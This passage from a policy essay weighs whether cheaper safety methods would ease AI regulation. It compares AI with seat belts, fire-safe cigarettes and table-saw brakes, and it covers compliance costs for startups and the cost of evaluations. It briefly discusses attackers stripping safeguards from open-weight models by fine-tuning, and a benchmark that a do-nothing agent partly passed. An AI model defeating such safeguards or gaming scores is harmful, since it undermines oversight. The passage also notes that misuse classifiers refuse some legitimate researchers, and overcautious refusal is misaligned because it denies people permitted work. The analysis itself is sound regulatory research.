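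In 2015 Kansas turned its requirement of 20 percent renewable power into a voluntary goal. Wind already supplied more than a fifth of the state's electricity, and wind companies accepted the change in return for legislators dropping a proposed tax. The companies no longer needed the rule, so they had little reason to defend it. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar, even though Republican districts had new clean energy factories. Those credits were subsidies, not binding rules, but an industry that couldn't protect its own income would probably have struggled to protect a mandate.

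### What AI has in common with these cases

In all three cases, governments could measure the harm. Scientists recorded ozone levels, health officials counted typhoid cases, and engineers can calculate the carbon dioxide from a power plant. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol even though scientists still disagreed about what had caused the hole over Antarctica. There is no equivalent measure of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and Bommasani and colleagues note that there is still no rigorous science of AI evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face gave the public a specific event to react to, but one incident does not show whether the danger is growing.

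Measurement alone was not enough to get strict rules passed in other industries either. Bommasani and colleagues recount that researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, yet the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. Tobacco companies had no safe cigarette to sell instead, so none stood to gain from a stricter rule the way DuPont did.

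AI developers do have products that a rule could favor, including models with better safeguards, and firms that sell evaluations and audits would benefit from a law requiring them. But Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers, so competitors can copy much of it. That lowers the cost of complying with a rule for everyone and gives Anthropic less to gain from a law that requires classifiers. A model with safeguards is also an imperfect substitute for an unrestricted one, whereas a refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold. For example, a biology classifier blocks some legitimate researchers.

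Rival spending on the 2026 elections showed that the AI industry is divided, but the division doesn't seem to depend on which companies can comply most cheaply. A rule that blocks a release also threatens a far larger share of income for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is frontier models, than CFC rules did for DuPont. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, according to Smith.

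The closest parallel to the ozone case would be a rule whose cost developers could pass on to customers in small amounts, such as a requirement to run a classifier that adds little to the cost of each query. The cost of a long delay before release would be harder to pass on.

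## Cheap safety fixes that industries still resisted

American carmakers, cigarette companies and toolmakers all resisted safety fixes that looked cheap. They would have had little reason to do so if, as premise 2 holds, companies opposed safety rules mainly because of the cost of the required method.

| Fix | Added cost | Available | Required in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | $9 per car as a Ford option | By the mid-1950s | 1968 |
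| Airbags | Roughly $200 to $300 per car as an option | Mid-1970s | 1998 model year |
| Cigarettes that go out when left alone | A few cents a pack at most | Prototypes in the 1980s, on sale in 2000 | New York in 2004, every state by 2011 |
| Table saws that stop on contact with skin | $58 to $74 in parts, far more with redesign | Developed in 1999, on sale in 2004 | Never |

### Seat belts and airbags

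In 1956 Ford built an advertising campaign around safety and offered seat belts for $9 on cars that sold for around $2,000. Arbel (2026) recounts in *Catalytic Regulation* that the campaign gave Ford no advantage over its competitors. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his executive Robert McNamara "is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." The industry concluded that safety doesn't sell, and many executives feared that talk of crashes would put buyers off. One disappointing year was weak evidence for that conclusion, since Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before.

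In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point belt, which holds the chest as well as the hips, and let its competitors use the design for free. American carmakers were still slow to adopt it. They argued that bad driving caused crashes and that buyers should decide whether they wanted belts. Blaming drivers also protected the carmakers in court, because an injured driver would have a stronger case if cars could easily be made safer.

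State laws and a scandal did more than the price of seat belts to end carmakers' resistance to them. Several states began requiring belts or fittings for them in the early 1960s, and by the middle of the decade carmakers had made front lap belts standard. In 1965 Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologize at a Senate hearing. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966 with no votes against it, and new cars had to have belts from 1968.

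The 1966 law also gave federal officials a general power to set safety standards, so carmakers who feared that one rule would lead to another were right. Regulators soon proposed airbags. They also pushed carmakers to fit 1974 models with a device that kept the engine from starting until the front passengers buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement the same year.

Carmakers had better arguments against airbags. The industry called them expensive, unproven and dangerous, and General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s. In 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then Ford's president, complained to President Nixon, whose administration delayed the airbag rule. Later administrations revived the rule and then repealed it, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that regulators had not justified the repeal. By 1990 Iacocca was running Chrysler and advertising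 airbags as standard equipment. Congress required them soon afterward, when much of the industry was already installing them. The warnings about danger were partly correct, since federal officials attribute more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes.

### Cigarettes that go out

A cigarette dropped on a sofa can smolder long enough to set it on fire. Bands of denser paper around a cigarette slow the flow of oxygen to the burning tip, so it usually goes out when nobody is drawing on it. In the early 1980s, fires started by smoking killed well over a thousand Americans a year. The National Fire Protection Association estimates that about one in four victims of such fires is not the smoker whose cigarette started the fire.

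Joe Moakley, a Massachusetts congressman, proposed a federal fire safety standard for cigarettes in 1979 after a cigarette fire killed a family in his district. Congress instead ordered a study, which concluded in 1987 that safer cigarettes were technically feasible and might be commercially feasible. Tobacco companies replied that smokers would dislike them, that laboratory tests didn't predict real fires, and that new designs might make the smoke more toxic. They also gave money to fire safety groups and argued for fire-resistant furniture. Yet *The case for fire safe cigarettes made through industry documents* (Gunja et al., 2002) used internal papers to show that Philip Morris had been developing such cigarettes in the 1980s.

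The added cost of a few cents a pack is too small to explain two decades of opposition. A company that sold a safer cigarette would have invited lawyers for burn victims to ask why it hadn't done so earlier. A fire standard would also have opened cigarette design to federal regulation, which the industry had largely escaped.

New York ended the deadlock by passing its own law in 2000 and enforcing a standard from 2004. Harvard researchers reported in 2005 that about 10 percent of New York's cigarettes burned to the end in a standard test, compared with nearly all of those from other states. They found no sign that sales had fallen or prices had risen. Other states copied the law, and in 2007 R.J. Reynolds announced that it would convert all its American brands. By then, selling two versions of every brand had become less practical, without any sudden drop in the cost of the paper bands.

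### Table saws that stop on skin

A table saw's blade sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. Stephen Gass developed SawStop, which runs a small electrical signal through the blade. Contact with skin changes the signal, which triggers a brake that stops the blade in milliseconds. The user usually gets a nick instead of losing a finger.

Gass first offered to license the device to manufacturers for about 8 percent of a saw's wholesale price. His company, SawStop, later sued them for refusing, and the Fourth Circuit's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015) summarizes its complaint. Ryobi allegedly agreed in January 2002 to a royalty starting at 3 percent, then stopped answering when SawStop asked it to correct a minor ambiguity. The complaint also alleges that manufacturers had agreed at an October 2001 meeting that either all of them would adopt the technology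 or none would, and that if none did, they could keep telling juries it wasn't viable. Hackaday (2017) reports Gass's claim that a Black & Decker lawyer warned in a 2001 talk that adopting the device could make any saw without it look defective.

At that stage of the lawsuit, the court had to assume that SawStop's allegations were true. The manufacturers had other concerns, including cost, the lack of testing in real use, and the chance that users would stop taking other precautions. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit upheld a ruling that SawStop had sued too late, so no court decided whether the manufacturers had made a secret agreement.

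The fear of liability was realistic. Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand on a Ryobi saw that his employer had bought for $179, and a jury awarded him $1.5 million. Gass testified that his device would add "less than $150" to the price. That could have nearly doubled the price of Osorio's saw, but the First Circuit's *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011) held that the jury could weigh the added cost against the danger.

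Gass petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a federal rule in 2003 and began selling his own saws, called SawStop, in 2004. The commission didn't propose a rule until 2017. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a revised proposal, estimated that the rule would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year. Only about 66 of the 437 comments on the 2017 version supported regulation. Even some woodworkers who owned a SawStop opposed the rule, because they wanted other people to be free to buy a cheaper saw.

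By then patents had become a serious obstacle. In 2017 SawStop won an order barring imports of a rival saw made by Bosch. A commissioner who voted against the 2023 proposal objected that the company behind the petition held more than 100 related patents, and that the CPSC risked creating a monopoly. Stanley Black & Decker claims that SawStop refused licenses to it, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009 for fear of losing sales, according to ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*. If so, both sides had turned down deals, since the manufacturers had declined to license the device in the early 2000s. That earlier refusal turned the device's inventor into a competitor, which made a rule that favored him harder for the manufacturers to accept.

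In February 2024, SawStop offered to share one key patent if the rule passed (Woodworking Network, *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*). The Federal Trade Commission still called for dropping the rule in September 2025, arguing that it would restrain competition, and members of both parties in Congress also opposed it (Carrier Management, 2025). The CPSC formally withdrew the proposal on September 29, and any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025).

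### How cheap the fixes really were

A defender of premise 2 can reply that some of these fixes were much more expensive than they looked. The CPSC's figures for bench saws, the small portable type that makes up 79 percent of sales, support this.

| Cost per bench saw, before license fees | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Parts for the device | $58 | $74 |
| Total added manufacturing cost | $193 | $651 |
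| Adding replacement parts over the saw's life | $311 | $769 |
| Adding the loss to buyers who are priced out | $338 | $1,210 |

Manufacturers would have to strengthen the saw to withstand the sudden stop and make room for the brake. The industry estimated that redesign and retooling would cost $2 million to $10 million per manufacturer, while Gass said the tooling for his first bench saw had cost about $700,000. The CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17 to 50 percent. License fees would probably have mattered less than redesign. An 8 percent royalty on a saw with a wholesale price of $300, for example, is $24.

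The two sides also disagree about running costs. Each time the brake fires, the owner needs a new cartridge and usually a new blade. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the manufacturers' trade association, puts the replacement cost at $155 to $210 and claims the brake fires more than once a year. SawStop's estimate, which the CPSC used, is once every nine years.

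Even so, the CPSC estimated that the device would prevent $3,153 in injury costs over the life of a bench saw, well above its highest estimate of the device's cost. But 69 percent of all injury costs in its analysis were for pain and suffering, which no one is billed for. If the same share applies to bench saws, the device would save only about $980 in medical costs and lost work, less than the highest estimate of its cost. A buyer comparing prices could easily decide that the device wasn't worth the money.

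Cost is a weaker explanation for cabinet saws, which sell for about $1,400 to $5,000 and don't need to be portable. The CPSC estimated the added manufacturing cost at $321 to $1,002 per saw. If cost had been the only obstacle, manufacturers would probably have started with their most expensive models, where the device would raise the price by the smallest percentage. Yet according to the First Circuit, no major manufacturer had adopted SawStop as of 2011.

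The reply also works for airbags, which were expensive and needed years of improvement. It fails for seat belts and cigarettes, because Ford charged customers $9 for the belts and New York's cigarettes did not become noticeably more expensive. Those two cases are the best evidence against premise 2.

### Whether the same reasons apply to AI

Liability for older products can outweigh the cost of a fix. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a company's own later improvement to prove that its earlier product was defective, but this protection usually doesn't cover improvements made by a competitor. Each saw manufacturer therefore had reason to hope that no other would adopt the brake.

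According to the CPSC, Americans owned about 8.2 million table saws in 2017, and injuries from them cost about $4 billion a year. Suppose adopting the brake helped victims recover 5 percent of that from manufacturers, or $200 million a year. Putting the brake on all the roughly 650,000 saws sold each year, at $193 each, would cost about $126 million. On these assumptions, liability would give the industry a reason to resist the brake even if it were free.

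AI developers have less to fear from their old products than saw makers do. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a classifier or retire the model, while a saw may stay in a garage for 20 years. Open-weight models are more like saws, since the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Arbel points out that good safety practices can become the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence law, so one developer's safeguard could raise what courts expect of the others. But Anthropic published the design and test results of its classifiers, which a company worried mainly about raising that standard would be unlikely to do. No public evidence shows that an AI developer has held back a safeguard to protect itself in court, though such evidence might come out only through a lawsuit, as it did with tobacco.

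The fear that one rule will lead to another applies more clearly to AI. Illinois has already gone beyond California and New York by requiring audits, and the money that AI investors and executives put into the 2026 elections far exceeded the cost of current paperwork. A cheaper safety method does little to calm this fear and may add to it, because legislators can then ask for more.

No known patent dispute has blocked an AI safety method. Arbel suggests allowing patents on safety techniques if the inventors must license them to everyone at modest rates. Stanley Black & Decker wanted a similar commitment from SawStop. The saw case suggests that legislators should settle license terms before requiring a patented method, though Volvo's seat belt shows that free access doesn't guarantee adoption.

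AI companies seem much less worried than 1950s carmakers that talk of danger will scare off buyers. Anthropic, for example, was open about holding back Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, evidently thinking the promise would help its reputation, but according to Arbel the team later got only 1 to 2 percent.

Cigarette fires are the closest match to AI misuse because they often killed people who had not bought the cigarettes. A biology classifier also mainly protects strangers, while the customer sees only refusals. Developers therefore have a motive to resist such safeguards even when they add almost nothing to computing costs. But Anthropic installed its classifiers before any law required them.

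Some AI users will object to compulsory safeguards on principle, as the woodworkers did. That objection is weaker when other people are in danger. A woodworker who chooses a cheaper saw mostly risks his own fingers, although Gass argued in JLC's *Table-Saw Lawsuit Rattles Power-Tool Industry* that everyone's insurance premiums pay for the injuries. Someone who removes the safeguards from an AI model may endanger people who had no say in the choice.

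## Who bears the cost: startups and open-weight developers

A rule that costs the average AI developer 1 percent of its budget can take a much larger share of a small developer's budget, because much compliance work requires about the same effort at any company. For example, The Future Society's estimate for the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act included €360,000 for documentation and quality management at every model size. Its lowest total, for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, was about €824,000. If a startup invested €5 million in a model and faced that bill, compliance would take about 14 percent of its total spending.

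| Investment in the model | Documentation and quality management, share of outlay | All compliance, share of outlay |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million (invented startup) | 6.2% | 14.1% |
| €61 million | 0.59% | 1.34% |
| €1,993 million | 0.02% | 0.07% |

The example probably overstates the startup's burden, because a smaller model may need less testing and The Future Society assumed San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times the European level. But even if internal evaluation cost half as much, compliance would still take 11 percent. The Parliament's draft set no computation threshold and explicitly covered models under free and open-source licenses, so a company this small could have had to comply.

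### Firm size and regulation outside AI

In the wider economy, small firms don't always spend the largest share of their wages on compliance. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely they relate to regulation and combined the ratings with American wage data from 2002 to 2014. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. The evidence suggested that the smallest firms spent less partly because legislators often exempt them, while the largest saved money by giving the work to specialists.

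The study did not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, and it excluded the cost of outside lawyers and accountants. A new AI company would probably spend heavily on both. Headcount is also a poor measure of size in AI, where a company with a few hundred staff can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows what can happen when a law exempts few small firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the arrival of new ones fell by 47.2 percent. In the paper's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements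 and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

The apps that left held only 3.3 percent of the market on average, so users lost much less than one would expect from the number of departures. The fall in new apps was more serious, because the number that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. The law therefore seems to have deterred promising apps as well as weak ones.

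It is hard to be sure how much of this GDPR caused. Apps from outside Europe disappeared at similar rates, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy policies, although the timing of those policies doesn't match the spike in departures. GDPR also restricted the use of personal data for advertising, so some developers lost revenue as well as paying for compliance.

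Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, found that profits fell by 2.1 percent at the technology companies most exposed to European consumers, while sales did not fall. They concluded that compliance costs caused most of the decline. Small companies lost more than large ones when they measured size by employees or assets, but not when they used sales. Frey and Presidente urge caution about this result because large firms dominate their data. Koski and Valmari's earlier *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance* also found that small and medium-sized European companies that depended on data fared worst.

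The loss of profit faded after about a year, as we would expect if companies were mostly paying to set up new systems. This is reassuring for an established company, but a startup with enough money for 12 months may not survive to the cheaper second year.

Mert Demirer, an economist who has studied GDPR's effect on data use, suggested to MIT Sloan that policymakers might exempt firms by size. Most frontier AI laws already do something similar.

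### Thresholds and how they age

A threshold based on training computation exempts small developers indirectly, because they can't afford very large training runs. According to O'Keefe and Frazier, 10²⁶ FLOP corresponded to roughly $100 million in training costs in 2023. But the price of computing keeps falling. If it falls 30 percent a year, the same run would cost about $17 million in 2028, and a company could cross the threshold without being large or rich.

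*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the training-compute thresholds used in AI rules. In April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, where the EU's heavier duties begin, and 2 exceeded 10²⁶. By the end of 2028, the median forecast is 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one. The 90 percent range for the higher threshold is wide, from 45 to 148 models. The number of regulated companies will grow more slowly than the number of models, because one developer can release many models.

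Better algorithms create the opposite problem. They let developers reach a given capability with less computation, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore miss more dangerous models, even as it covers more harmless ones. Legislators could lower the threshold to catch the dangerous models, but the same report warns that thresholds set below the frontier may burden developers unnecessarily.

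SB 1047 accounted for falling prices by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. This would have exempted small developers, but opponents complained that a competitor could train an equally large model a few months later for less than $100 million and escape the law. Cheaper computing doesn't affect the $500 million revenue thresholds in SB 53 and RAISE, but a company with billions from investors and no product would fall below them. O'Keefe and Frazier describe proposals that would cover such a company by basing the threshold on its total spending on AI research or computing.

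Any threshold also creates a problem for companies just above it. The American wage data suggest that the relative burden can be heaviest for firms that have outgrown their exemptions but are still too small to spread the cost. This hardly matters under the current state laws, since even Rinehart's highest estimate of the cost of RAISE paperwork is about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. Mandatory independent testing could cost such a company much more, especially if it delayed the company's only product.

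### Objections from below the threshold

Startups that SB 1047 would not have covered still campaigned against it, partly because they hope to grow. Andreessen Horowitz, which warned about the legal costs the bill would bring startups, invests in companies it hopes will become large enough to face such rules.

A large company's duties can also reach its customers. A developer that must prevent misuse may require by contract that businesses building on its model check their users or accept liability. In the EU, a business that modifies a model can become its legal provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

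Small companies also depend on models that larger ones give away. The AI Alliance warned in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that compliance costs might discourage these releases. The alliance is a group of developers and researchers that includes IBM and Meta, so some members had their own reasons to oppose the bill. But the concern is plausible, because a company earns little directly from a free model and so has less reason to pay to make it comply.

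Companies may also expect a threshold to fall. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computation threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them. The version of SB 1047 that the AI Alliance opposed also covered models that performed similarly to those trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, on benchmarks the bill did not define. A small developer with an unusually efficient model could not have known whether the bill covered that model.

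A cheaper safety method would make companies less worried about growing past a threshold or taking on a supplier's duties. It would be less reassuring to companies that fear the threshold will be lowered, because legislators can more easily justify covering small developers once compliance is cheap.

### France, Germany and Mistral

In late 2023, concern for young companies nearly kept binding rules for general-purpose models out of the AI Act. Negotiators were discussing tiered rules, with heavier duties for the most capable models. Proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, according to The Future Society, so developers could not tell whether they would face the heavier duties.

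In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should address uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, which was founded in Paris that spring, raised €105 million in June and released its first open-weight model in September. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that Europe should regulate products instead of models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company, also campaigned against the Parliament's approach. Germany had Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer that announced more than $500 million in funding that November.

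The cost of compliance doesn't seem to explain the dispute. The Future Society's figure of €824,000 would have been less than 1 percent of what Mistral had raised in June. If Mistral had released four models in a year and paid for documentation only once, the total would have been about €2.2 million, or 2 percent. These figures leave out delay and legal exposure, which could have hurt a young company competing with OpenAI. But the governments were also defending an industrial policy. They wanted European companies that could compete with American ones, and they objected to regulating models themselves.

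In a December compromise, negotiators kept binding duties for general-purpose models but reserved the heavier ones for the most capable, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Open-source models below this threshold were exempt from some of the documentation. That month, The Future Society counted only two private companies with models above that level, OpenAI and Inflection (unconfirmed). Both are American, so the heavier duties probably applied to no European developer when negotiators agreed on them.

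President Emmanuel Macron criticized the deal within days, but France voted for it in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its new flagship model without open weights, which embarrassed some of the politicians who had defended the company as an open European alternative.

No safety method became cheaper during these weeks. The threshold, the open-source exemption and pressure to finish the Act before the 2024 European elections did more to make an agreement possible. Mistral's later behavior also suggests that a company can afford to comply with a rule and still want less regulation. In July 2025, Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, and that same month Mistral agreed to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

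### Safeguards that must survive release

The obstacle for open-weight developers is often that they can't carry out a duty, however much they spend. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't see what they do with it, withdraw it, or stop them from removing its safeguards.

The AI Alliance made this case against SB 1047's shutdown duty, which extended to models that others had built from the original. Developers could exempt models without hazardous capabilities, but they had to decide before training whether a model would qualify, taking into account what outside experts might get it to do by modifying it. The alliance called this nearly impossible and asked legislators to limit duties to what developers can control.

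That limit makes sense for a shutdown switch, since punishing a developer for failing to recall copies from other people's computers would not make anyone safer. It is less convincing as a general principle, because the developer controls the decision to publish, and a company could escape duties that ended at publication by giving its model away. The alliance replies that open release improves safety by letting outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities. This is true of many flaws, but people who have already downloaded a model don't have to install the fix.

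A technical solution would have to be part of the model itself. The most encouraging results come from filtering dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether further training on relevant text could restore the biological knowledge the filtered models lacked. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens, and held up better than models with other defenses in every case but one. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, which matters because many users adapt open models for innocent purposes.

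But 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the models' 550 billion training tokens, so the test doesn't show how well filtering would resist a much larger effort. The models were also small, trained with about 1/4,000 of the computation set by the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. And a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt. Filtering would probably be harder to apply to hacking than to biology, because much of the knowledge useful for hacking also makes a model good at programming.

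Filtering helps only developers that train a model from the start. A startup that adapts someone else's model gets whatever the original developer didn't filter out. A developer that has already trained a model would have to train it again, which could cost the invented startup most of another €5 million.

Another approach, tamper-resistant training, is meant to make a finished model's safeguards harder to remove. It would be easier to add to existing models, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that current safeguards of this kind improve baseline safety but do not eliminate the harmful knowledge a model acquired in its original training. *Deep Ignorance* found that combining the approaches gave stronger protection. For now, nobody knows how to guarantee that an open-weight model will keep its safeguards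 after release, so developers could not be sure of complying with a law that required it.

### Savings that would reach these developers

Startups would gain most from reductions in fixed costs. If shared templates halved the €360,000 for documentation and quality management, the invented startup would save about 3 percent of its outlay, while the developer of the largest model in The Future Society's estimate would save less than 0.01 percent. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect templates and common standards to reduce the cost of documenting a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

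They also note that developers often spend less showing that they have followed specific rules than arguing that their own approach is adequate. Flexible laws such as SB 53, which let each developer write its own framework, may therefore suit companies with large policy staffs better than small companies. Specific rules can still cost more if they require pointless work.

Cheaper computation doesn't change the balance between startups and large companies in the same way. A startup that matched Anthropic's savings on classifiers would save the same proportion of its running costs as a large company. But it would first have to decide what to block, generate examples and check that the classifier doesn't refuse harmless requests, so a ready-made classifier would help it much more than a published design.

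O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI tools to narrow large firms' advantage by doing work that now needs compliance staff. A startup could then pay for a few hours of computing instead of a full-time employee. But the tools can't shorten a waiting period set by law, such as O'Keefe and Frazier's example of a rule that bars developers from releasing the weights of their most advanced models for six months. A closed developer could sell access during that time, while a company whose business depends on open release might have nothing to sell.

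Open-weight developers need safeguards that last after release, so making a closed company's classifier even cheaper would not help them. They also need duties they can carry out before release, such as filtering the training data, testing how easily others can restore dangerous abilities, and publishing the results.

A method that is cheap only for large closed developers would probably deepen the political split. Suppose a law required a working misuse filter on every copy of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic could comply by running classifiers on their own servers, and the law would handicap competitors that give their models away. The closed companies might drop their opposition or even support the law, while open-weight developers would oppose it as a de facto ban. Startups that build on free models would have reason to join them, and governments that see open models as their best chance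 of competing with American companies might too, as France did in 2023.

The law might still pass, because the companies with the most money to spend against it would have stopped fighting it. Legislators could also exempt open-weight models to win more support, but those models have the safeguards that are easiest to remove.

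## The cost of evaluating and auditing AI systems

A regulator can enforce a safety rule only if it can find out whether developers have followed it. Some duties are easy to check, such as publishing a safety framework online. But to check a developer's claim that its model can't help someone build a biological weapon, an outsider has to test the model or examine the developer's own tests. Premise 4 is that rules become easier to enforce as this checking gets cheaper. The savings would matter little to a frontier developer, since a $100,000 test is trivial beside a $25 billion training run, but much more to the governments, nonprofits and auditors that check developers' work.

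### Designing tasks and timing people

Many evaluations now test agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Evaluators first have to write the tasks, each with clear instructions, a working software environment and a reliable way to score the result. The nonprofit METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Building and running a suite like this can take months of staff time.

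METR measures how long a task takes a person by having skilled people attempt it. They average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The original task suite drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. In a separate study described by The Decoder, METR priced skilled human work at $150 an hour. At that rate, the attempts would have cost about $380,000.

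Measuring how long humans take is much more expensive for longer tasks. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. Having three people attempt each of the other 26 would take at least 624 hours, or about $94,000. If each task took a month of work instead of a day, this would cost about $1.9 million.

### Running the tests and reading the records

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that tests agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Costs vary widely between tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks at roughly $800, but a single pass through one of them, GAIA, has cost as much as $2,829. PaperBench, a separate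 benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent.

These prices mostly cover one attempt at each task, which is weak evidence for a safety decision. On one customer service benchmark, an agent's score fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it had to perform consistently over eight runs. Running all of HAL's evaluations eight times would cost about $320,000.

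Someone then has to read the records of what the agents did, because scores can be badly misleading. In the original version of the same customer service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. When HAL reviewed its records, it found a setup that leaked test data, and it removed that setup in December 2025. If a person spent ten minutes on each of HAL's 21,730 runs, the review would take about 3,600 hours. At $150 an hour, it would cost roughly $540,000, more than 13 times the cost of the runs.

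Trials with human volunteers are the most expensive kind of evaluation. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. The trial measured how much a model helps an unskilled person in practice, which is what regulators most want to know about biological misuse. The group with AI was not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks.

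A similar trial that paid 150 volunteers $30 an hour for 60 hours each would spend $270,000 on their pay, before laboratory space, materials and supervisors. The time such a trial takes is an even bigger problem for enforcement. Active Site tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to be public.

### Why frontier tests keep getting more expensive

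*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined model prices with records of how much text models read and wrote on three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Yet the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models were larger and did far more reasoning, which outweighed the falling price of computation.

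The estimated increase is very rough because it is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. If costs rose 18-fold each year, a $40,000 evaluation would cost about $13 million two years later, which suggests that growth at the top of the range can't last. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, across all models stayed about the same. But the newest and most capable models matter most to a regulator, and their testing costs rose.

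Longer tasks are another reason for the increase. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the British government, found in *More compute, more capability* that the computation an agent needs, measured in tokens, grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, one attempt at a task that needs a billion tokens would cost $5,000, and eight attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $1.2 million.

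Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, looked at the longest tasks each new frontier model can complete in half of its attempts, and found that the cost of using the AI relative to paying a person has not increased. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the same data, reached the opposite conclusion. Even if Redwood is right, evaluators will have to pay much more as they move from testing models on hour-long tasks to week-long ones.

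### What regulators can afford

Of the three main public bodies that test or supervise frontier models, only the EU's AI Office can help enforce a binding AI law against their developers. The other two depend on developers' cooperation.

| Body | Resources | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek access, with fines for violations |
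| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | Tests models before release by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million a year | Tests models by agreement |

Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* takes the office's staff numbers from a European Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament. Many of the 140 staff do other work. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units responsible for compliance and for the most advanced models, and reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

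The Commission began using its new powers soon after they took effect in August 2026. According to the trade site Forkast, the Commission sent formal information requests to more than 30 model providers on August 29 and had issued no fines by early September. With 71 people for more than 30 providers, there are fewer than 2.4 officials per provider, some of whom have other duties. Forkast reports that the AI Office can also inspect a provider's premises. An inspection takes more staff time than reviewing a written reply.

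More money would not immediately solve this shortage, because the same few people can work for AI companies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described an earlier period when the office had recruited some excellent researchers but had not filled the posts of safety chief and lead scientific adviser. A tool that saves experts' time may therefore help a regulator more than one that cuts computing costs by the same amount.

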